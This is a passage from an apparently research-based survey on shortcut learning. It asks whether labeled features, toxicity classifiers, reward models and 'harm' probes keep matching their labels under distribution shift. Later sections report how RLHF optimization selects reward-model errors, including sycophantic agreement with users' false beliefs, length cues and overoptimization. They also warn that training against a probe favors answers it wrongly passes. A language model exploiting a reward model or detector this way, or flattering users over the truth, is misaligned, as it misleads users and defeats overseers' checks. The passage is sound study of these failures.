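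The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Faulty models got a median rating of 4 from people who saw no explanation and 3 from people who saw one but didn't know about possible cues. The median fell to 2, which amounts to rejecting the model, only among people who knew about the cues and used concept activation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing kinds of explanation and is more optimistic, arguing that some may be able to reveal unknown cues.

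Checks of feature labels have the same weakness, because they only cover cues that someone has thought of. Researchers can use harmless passages with violent words to test whether a "harm" feature responds to those words, but they may never think to test a less obvious cue, such as the formatting of one data source.

### Three places for a mismatch

A label can fail after a distribution shift for any of three reasons. The model may not represent the concept, as in the pictures where the vehicle was no longer decodable. It may represent the concept but base its output on a cue, as on Waterbirds. Or it may represent the concept in a different feature from the one people labeled, as may have happened with some of BERT's neurons.

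Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the model on new inputs in which the suspected cue no longer goes with the concept. They measure the model's output, the labeled feature and a new probe's output on each input. They train the probe on a separate dataset in which the cue and the concept vary independently.

| Where the mismatch is | New probe | Labeled feature | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
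| The model lacks the concept | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| The output relies on a cue | Works | Works | Fails |
| The label is on a different feature | Works | Fails | Works or fails |

Two mismatches can also occur together. If the new probe works but the labeled feature and the output both fail, the model represents the concept, but the feature is mislabeled and the output relies on something else.

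Each case needs a different remedy. If the label is on the wrong feature, people can move it to the direction that the new probe found, without changing the model. If the output relies on a cue, the label may be right, and refitting the last layer may be enough. If the model lacks the concept, relabeling won't help, and the model needs different training.

The new probe needs the most care because its result can mislead. It can miss a concept that the model represents, either because it was trained on too few examples or because a linear classifier can't recover the concept from the model's activations. It can also succeed by computing the concept itself from simpler information, which is why Hermann and Lampinen's comparison with an untrained network is useful. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the direction it found. To test that, researchers can change the activations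 along that direction and see whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

The probe can also succeed by using another cue that nobody thought to balance. Testing it on text from several unrelated sources reduces this risk, because a cue that predicts the label in one source is less likely to predict it in all of them. None of the three measurements helps with inputs for which people haven't yet decided what the label means.

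## Whether larger models and broader training data remove shortcuts

Many of the classifiers that relied on shortcuts were small by current standards and were trained on narrow sets of pictures, such as the few thousand in Waterbirds. Developers now train models on billions of pictures, or on much of the text on the internet, before anyone labels a feature inside them. If shortcuts come from small models and narrow data, those classifiers are a poor guide to these newer models.

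### Why scale might help

The simplest argument that broader data remove shortcuts is that they include more combinations of cue and label. A learner can rely on a cue as long as the training data seldom contradict it, and broad data contradict most cues somewhere. For example, a large enough photo collection includes cows on beaches and tanks in sunshine. Combinations that were absent from narrower data become rare, which makes *W* finite in the earlier bound and gives the learner some examples that correct its reliance on the cue.

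A second argument is that models already learn complicated human concepts in fine detail. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet models trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses, and almost none of the computer-generated portraits on a well-known website were visibly malformed. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and they shrink with more data.

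The generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn more than crude cues. But a face generator produces typical faces from its training distribution, so it succeeds in-distribution, as the image classifiers also did. A feature used as a detector has to handle whatever inputs arrive. Grace also claims only that the remaining error may be small enough to be harmless. Under a distribution shift, whether it is harmless depends on how often the new inputs fall where the error is.

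John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect models to learn human concepts. It combines three claims. The first is that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details affects anything far away. For a gas in a box, the summary is a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule. The second is that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries, because prediction requires them. If this is right, a "tree" feature should keep matching its label on new inputs, because the concept comes from the structure of the world and not from one sample. The argument is most persuasive for physical objects. What counts as harm depends partly on what people care about, so it is less clear that every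 good predictor needs the same summary of it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They also measured the extent of this convergence.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared image models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the ten other pictures with the closest activations in the image model. It did the same for the picture's caption in the language model, then calculated what share of the ten appeared on both lists. Better language models overlapped more with the image models. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

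Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger models should converge on the same representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best available representation, and deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, so large ones should learn the same simple one. The first reason works against shortcuts, because a rule that identifies cows by the grass around them fails when a task depends on the cow itself. The third could work for or against shortcuts, since a bias toward simplicity also led the networks of Shah and colleagues to rely on a cue.

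The paper also proves convergence for an idealized world. Certain learners represent two observations *a* and *b* by vectors whose inner product, apart from a constant, equals their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))]

This number is positive if *a* and *b* occur together more often than by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both kinds of learner reach the same result.

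That shared result includes the correlations that shortcuts use. Suppose cows appear in 1% of scenes, grass in 20% and sand in 10%, and that cows appear with grass in 0.95% of scenes and with sand in 0.02%. The PMI of cow and grass is ln(0.0095/0.002) = 1.56, and that of cow and sand is ln(0.0002/0.001) = −1.61. A perfect learner of this kind would place cows near grass and away from sand, which reflects the world accurately but doesn't separate the animal from its background. Similarly, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the social biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately, but not to remove them.

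The proof also requires pictures and captions to carry the same information. A reviewer of the paper suggested the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a counterexample, because its meaning is hard to show in a picture. Many other value-laden concepts are also hard to show this way.

### Later tests of convergence

The highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

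Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise similarity scores. On some measures, models with more activations per layer score as more similar even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favors models with more layers. The paper corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the picture-caption pairs to estimate the scores chance would produce. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 on agreement about nearest neighbors.

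The agreement between image models and language models may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be a loosely related object, because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million and found that the overlap between the two kinds of model's nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in large sets, so the size of the set doesn't explain the fall. Image and language models agreed well on broad categories but less well on the arrangement within them. For example, with more pictures to choose from, an image model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

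Researchers still disagree about how far models' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models increasingly agree on which samples are related, even across the whole dataset, but agree much less on exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best layer may have removed the global trend. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and reports that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity on that measure must therefore come from the models' shared construction.

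Agreement on broad categories makes it more likely that a model has some feature for violence, but it gives little reason to expect that a feature labeled "violence" separates harm from surgery where people would.

Models can also agree because they rely on the same cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly they showed cues that usually accompany that class, then measured how much accuracy each model lost when the cues were weak. Different models tended to have large losses on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity between models can't establish what their representations are about.

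### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of its test pictures of cartons do. A standard 50-layer network recognized 48% of the carton test pictures, compared with 76% of test pictures overall.

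The researchers put a transparent watermark with different Chinese text on every test picture. A network that treats such text as a sign of a carton should then mistake other objects for cartons and recognize more of the real cartons. The table shows the change in percentage points for seven models. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, can classify a picture without labeled examples by comparing it with the names of the classes.

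| Model | Training pictures | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | −6.5 | +18 |
| Large vision transformer | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| Large vision transformer (CLIP) | 400 million with captions | −4.4 | +12 |
| Huge vision transformer | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
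| Huge vision transformer (CLIP) | 2 billion with captions | −3.6 | +16 |

The last column is the better measure of the shortcut. Text across a picture can lower accuracy just by covering the object, but it probably wouldn't make cartons easier to recognize unless the model used it as a cue. Among the models trained only on ImageNet, the newer and larger ones lost much less accuracy overall but still gained 30 points or more on cartons. Broader data roughly halved that gain. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so a gain of 12 points is six pictures, and the differences among the models with broad data may not mean much.

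Broad data did not remove the watermark cue because it is common on the web. The researchers found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures that developers use to train versions of CLIP. But the watermark influenced CLIP far less than it influenced the 50-layer ResNet. Across all test pictures, it raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.56 percentage points in the ResNet and by at most 0.03 points in the three versions of CLIP. Adding the watermark could change CLIP's prediction to "carton" when a picture already resembled one, but rarely did so when the picture showed something quite different, such as a goldfish.

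### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Li and colleagues also built a dataset with two planted cues for telling city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Both cues were wrong in only 0.25% of the pictures. Many methods, including some designed to reduce shortcuts, made networks rely less on one cue and more on the other.

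Removing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose that a linear classifier receives three signals: the car, the background and the object. Each is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, with independent errors. A least-squares fit gives each signal a weight of 0.9/(1 + 2 × 0.81) = 0.34. If developers rebalance the data so that the background no longer predicts the label, its weight falls to zero and the other two weights rise to 0.9/(1 + 0.81) = 0.50. The classifier then relies more on the car, as the developers intended, but its reliance on the object grows by the same amount.

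Real networks are more complicated, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a theory of when the effect occurs. It adds that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them. Balancing the topics in the training data for a "harm" probe could likewise make the probe depend more on tone.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's version of CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Broad training therefore left a smaller but still clear problem, since CLIP's worst-group accuracy was about 70%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for a network trained on Waterbirds in the standard way.

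In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimals, a benchmark of natural photographs showing the same kinds of animals on common and less common backgrounds. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original benchmark loses more than 5 percentage points on the less common backgrounds. Two of the models had nearly the same losses as before, about 10 and 6 points, when a program isolated the animal from its surroundings, so the background can't be the only cause for those two. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the benchmark's losses mainly to differences in viewpoint and in the animals' size in the picture, and to confusion between similar species. As with the chest X-rays, a drop in accuracy on new pictures isn't enough to determine what caused it.

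*From What to How* (2025) provides better evidence that scale helps. It tested how well models distinguish real members of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue, and larger versions of CLIP consistently did better. CLIP also resisted such cues better than ordinary linear classifiers. It did worse when a class name was ambiguous, as with "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and when a picture contained written words. The failure with "crane" comes from the label, so a better representation of birds and machines can't fix it.

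### Models trained without labels

Language models and many image models learn mostly without human labels. This removes one source of shortcuts, because training doesn't reward the model for using cues that predict a class label. But *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used heatmap methods to examine models trained this way and found that they often reached good answers for the wrong reasons. Developers build many other systems on these models, and those systems can inherit the problem.

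The clearest examples come from pathology. Developers train large "foundation models" on microscope images of tissue, mostly without diagnostic labels. Others then fit small classifiers to the models' activations, much as researchers fit a probe to a language model. Medical centers differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory procedures, so a tissue image can contain signs of which center it came from.

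*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models. All of them strongly represented the medical center an image came from, and a classifier could predict the center from the activations more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models misidentified a cancer, the wrong label tended to come from images of other cancers from the same center. The study introduced a robustness index, which measures whether an image's nearest neighbors in activation space tend to share its biology or its medical center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models scored above 1, meaning that neighbors shared biology more often than medical center.

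Robustness did rise with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69) in a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarizes. But none of the 20 was fully robust, and correcting both the stains and the activations didn't eliminate the losses between centers. *HERO* (2026) describes a newer model trained on 500 million image tiles from about 575,000 slides. Its developers report that it is less sensitive to the center, scanner and stain than any model they compared it with.

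A classifier can ignore information about the medical center, so a model that represents the center hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested when this information causes errors by varying how strongly the center predicted the diagnosis in the classifier's training data. As the correlation grew, performance fell for most models. Two models that had also learned from text represented the center less strongly, and their performance held up well on a breast cancer dataset even at high correlations. The pretrained model makes the cue available, but the labeled sample determines how much the classifier gains by using it.

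### Answering from memory

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can make a similar mistake by relying on facts that are almost always true. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Across seven kinds of image, leading models at the time counted correctly an average of 17% of the time. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar setting contributed to the errors. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it.

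Models had improved by the next year, but the problem remained. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested counting in 16 vision-language models, using pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual number for the animal or object.

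These errors fit the definition of a shortcut. The intended rule is to count the ears, and the cue is that the animal is a rabbit. Relying on the cue gives the right answer for nearly every real photograph, but it fails when the pictured rabbit does not have two ears. Training on more real photographs would not help much, because real rabbits have two ears.

Gavrikov and colleagues also found that when the models gave wrong answers, their activations still contained some of the evidence needed for the right one. The experiments that refitted a network's last layer had a similar result.

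### Why inconsistency is not the same as a shortcut

The newest models do very well on simple questions when they get a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions, because each group started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants.

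Random mistakes that involve no cue would also produce a drop, so this drop alone doesn't show that a model uses shortcuts. A model that makes an error on 3% of its tries, regardless of the question, is right four times in a row with probability 0.97^4, or 89%, and sixteen times in a row with probability 0.97^16, or 61%.

A shortcut can produce consistent errors. The network that sorted stars from moons by their location would make the same mistake on the same picture every time. Researchers can detect a shortcut by finding out which inputs cause the errors. If variants of a prompt differ only in a suspected cue, and a model fails on the same variant in every run, the cue is a plausible explanation. If its errors are scattered across runs of the same prompt, they are more likely to come from randomness in how it produces answers.

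Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. This fits the difficulty models had with the altered pictures, but a model can misread a picture without using a shortcut. The exam therefore mainly shows that a model can score well on one try and still be unreliable.

### The labeled sample stays small

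Larger models and broader data have weakened many shortcuts, so the early COVID-19 detectors are a poor guide to how badly current models will fail.

Whether a feature label fits depends on both the model's training data and the examples people use to fit a probe or name an SAE latent. The training data has grown enormously, but those examples don't grow with the model. A "harm" probe can therefore still learn to detect where its prompts came from rather than whether they are harmful.

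*Spuriosity Rankings* separates the effects of the two samples. CLIP remained relatively robust on pictures with weak cues when it classified them by comparing them with class names. Its robustness fell significantly when the researchers kept its image features unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to them using ImageNet's labels. The broad training was the same in both cases, so the loss came from fitting the labels, the step that most resembles training a probe.

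Larger models can even make it harder to tell whether a probe has found the right concept. A linear probe can generally fit any labeling of a thousand prompts if it uses at least a thousand activations, and the layers of large language models have several thousand. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is then no evidence that the probe has found the right concept.

A larger model may make the intended concept easier to find. If harm changes a larger model's activations more than tone does, a probe trained on the same thousand prompts could be better. Researchers may also be able to avoid fitting labels by asking a language model directly whether a passage is harmful. Experiments on image models can't show how often either approach works for value-laden concepts, so the evidence has to come from models that process text.

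## Toxicity classifiers and reward models

A "harm" feature differs from the image classifiers because its label is value-laden and because it is internal to a model rather than the model's output. Toxicity classifiers and reward models also have value-laden labels, since they predict human value judgments, but they output a score that auditors can compare directly with what people think.

### The word "gay" in Wikipedia comments

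Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a network that detects toxic comments on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled 127,820 comments for training, marking a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

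The cause was the mix of comments in the training data. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study. The last is approximate because it is calculated from them and from the share of held-out comments that were toxic (9.6%).

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
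| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that raises the score of every comment containing "gay" will therefore be right more often than not in-distribution. Its mistakes barely affect held-out test results, because only one comment in 200 contains the word.

To expose the cue, the researchers created 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, by putting many identity words into the same templates, such as "I am a ..." and "I hate all ...". For each word, they compared the share of harmless sentences that the classifier labeled toxic (the false positive rate) with the share for all words together.

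They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the words most overrepresented in toxic comments. The total gap between the individual false positive rates and the overall rate fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it, so the improvement came from breaking the correlation, not from the extra data. On ordinary held-out comments, the AUC was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after, so the standard test could hardly distinguish the two classifiers even though they treated identity words quite differently.

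Most of the gap remained, and later kinds of network had the same problem. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" nontoxic. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier work in which classifiers built on the language model BERT gave too much weight to identity words and too little to their context.

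### When the raters' judgments are the problem

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for offensive or abusive language. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in the African American English dialect. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the other.

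Outsiders may misread phrases that the dialect's speakers don't consider toxic. A public toxicity detector scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

The researchers tested whether such misreadings affect the labels. They asked new crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% among workers who saw only the tweet, 33.1% among those who also saw the dialect, and 30.1% among those told to consider race.

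The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the original labels depended on what the workers knew about the author. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Speakers of the dialect understand such phrases as harmless, which is better evidence that the original judgments were wrong.

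This failure differs from the one Dixon and colleagues found. The raters of Wikipedia comments would presumably have labeled "I am a gay man" correctly, and the classifier got it wrong by following a cue. Many of the tweets, however, have labels that people would reject if they understood the dialect. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up to the Wikipedia study, states that its tests assume the labels are reliable.

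The two errors add up in a simple way. Let *F* be the classifier's answer, *L* the label and *C* the answer that people would endorse, each of them yes or no. If *F* differs from *C*, then either *F* differs from *L* or *L* differs from *C*, so:

*P*(*F* ≠ *C*) ≤ *P*(*F* ≠ *L*) + *P*(*L* ≠ *C*)

A test against the labels measures only the first term on the right. Suppose a classifier reproduces the uninformed workers' judgments perfectly, and the judgments of the workers who considered race are the ones people would endorse. The uninformed workers answered "yes" 12.4 percentage points more often, so the classifier is wrong in at least 12.4% of cases, despite a measured accuracy of 100%. A larger test set labeled by the same kind of worker won't reveal this error, and a better learner will only reproduce it more exactly.

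This failure does not require a distribution shift. The classifier is already wrong in-distribution, and it may go on matching its labels perfectly on new data. The remedy is also different. Dixon and colleagues could add harmless passages because their labels were right in 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked. More tweets labeled by the same uninformed workers would strengthen the bias. Only different instructions or different raters can correct it, and where people disagree about the boundary of the concept, they first have to decide what *C* is.

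Both errors can occur together. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the first collection marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues measured these mistakes against the workers' labels, so the classifier was also using the dialect as a cue and exaggerating the bias in its data. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

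Image labels can also be wrong, as when software counted a possible pneumonia as a definite one, but further tests on the patient could in principle settle the correct label. No comparable test exists for offensiveness, so it is easy to overlook the second term when looking only at the image cases.

### Reward models and the length of answers

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers show raters a question with two answers, record the choice, and train the network to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

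*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The reward model is in effect a detector for "good answer", with the raters' choices as its labels.

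Length was the first cue that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. One set, WebGPT, consists of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores of the reward model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question.

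A weak cue could become this influential because the model had learned little else. Its choices matched the raters' on 61.5% of held-out comparisons, not much more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The researchers tracked individual comparisons through training and found that most barely affected the model, while its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length. As in the planted-cue experiments, the network relied on an available cue instead of a property that was hard for it to detect.

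Training on these scores raised the language model's average answer length from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. The share was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions, so the improvement's dependence on length varied a lot with the data.

### Cues in newer reward models

Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some reward models now have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on grade-school math problems, comparing a wrong answer with both a short correct answer and a padded version of it. An older model favored the padding, but several newer ones penalized it, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation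 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models marked down longer answers in math.

Formatting is a less clear case. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one property at a time, such as length, lists or jargon, and compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut because they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs.

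So a strong preference for some property isn't enough to show that a reward model follows a cue. The raters may share the preference, in which case it's still unclear whether people would endorse it on reflection. The training data showed a milder form of the same preference. Raters had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% across all five properties, but slightly increased it for lists and flattery.

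A preference for agreeing with the user has been harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found a similar problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took many prompts in which a user states a false belief and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

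Shapira and colleagues trace this tilt to the raters' choices. They prove that a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly favors agreement on average only if the raters do, measured by their log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. The reward model's labels contain the same error that Sap and colleagues found in the labels of tweets.

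The finding could be a reason to replace human raters with written principles, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows that judgments made under a sound principle can still violate it. The researchers fitted a reward model to the choices of a language model applying a written constitution, a document of principles for an AI's behavior. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see and correct the wrong sign because their reward model was a sum of named qualities, which most reward models are not.

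Reward models also provide a small test of whether features keep matching their labels. Fein and colleagues found a direction for length by subtracting the average activation for concise math answers from the average for padded ones, then removed it from the activations before the model computed its score. In the older model, the correlation between length and score on a broad set of other prompts fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so a direction found on a narrow sample still matched its label on different text. Removing a direction for agreement worked much less well, because it also reduced the model's preference for users' *correct* suggestions or had other drawbacks. Length may have been easier to remove cleanly because it is a simple, countable property, whereas misplaced agreement depends on who is right.

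### How optimization selects the errors

Training a language model against a reward model makes an answer more common in proportion to how well it scores, even if the score is mistakenly high. A scan from a new hospital can also mislead a classifier, but nobody selected the scan for its ability to do so.

In the idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, let *P*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before training and *Q*(*y*) its probability afterwards. Then:

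*Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y*) = e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here *β* is the strength of the optimization, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The left side is the ratio whose largest value is *W* in the earlier bound on errors under a shift. In a hospital shift, that ratio has no particular connection to the classifier's mistakes, but under optimization it is largest for the highest-scoring answers, which include those the reward model overrates most. Good answers that the model underrates become rarer, so people are less likely to see them and correct their scores.

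Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores all of these answers one point higher than answers that correct the user. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by e^*β*. With the same reward model, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% when *β* = 1 and to 83% when *β* = 3.

The same happens without any training if a developer generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of answers are bad but outscore all the good ones, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is bad 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16), and the highest-scoring of 100 is bad 63% of the time. A test on randomly drawn answers would put the reward model's failure rate at 1% regardless of *N*.

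Optimization can make answers better or worse, depending on which ones the reward model scores highly. When Shapira and colleagues sampled more answers per prompt, agreement with false beliefs increased on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and decreased on prompts where it scored correction higher.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect over a wide range of optimization strengths. To know the true quality of every answer, it used one large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. As optimization against one of these copies continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the decline overoptimization, the regime in which a higher score on the imperfect reward model means lower true reward. The decline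 came from differences between the copy and the gold model that grew under optimization. Rater mistakes can't explain it, because the gold model defines what is right in this setup. The initial rise shows that an imperfect reward model can still be useful up to a point.

As with the image classifiers, correcting for one cue may just lead a model to rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Llama 3.2 3B with and without a penalty on long answers.

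| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, probably because expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to score them poorly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only this and length would have considered the correction a success. The result comes from one language model and one reward model, and the size of the effect may not be typical.

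Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the reward model's reliance to another cue, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on which answers the language model will produce after training, which the fixed set doesn't determine. In their proof, the same corrected reward model, with the same test results, succeeds with one starting language model and fails with another. They recommend testing on answers produced under optimization and measuring several cues at once. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another cue.

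Whether an internal feature is exposed to this kind of shift depends on how people use it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a way to detect agreement, and they mention a linear probe on the model's activations as one option. They warn that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its systematic errors. When people only read a probe's output, the probe receives whatever new inputs happen to arrive, as a classifier does at a new hospital. Once that output becomes part of the reward, training favors answers that the probe wrongly passes, so a low error rate measured beforehand is no longer good evidence of how often the probe will be wrong.

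## Internal features labeled "harm"

A feature inside a language model is harder to check than the output of a toxicity classifier or a reward model, because people see only a number and the label someone gave it. Two studies from 2025 tested features labeled "harm" on new data. In one, probes that were almost perfect on held-out prompts missed most, and sometimes all, of the harmful prompts in new collections. In the other, a probe for the same concept stayed almost perfect.

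### Probes that missed new harmful prompts

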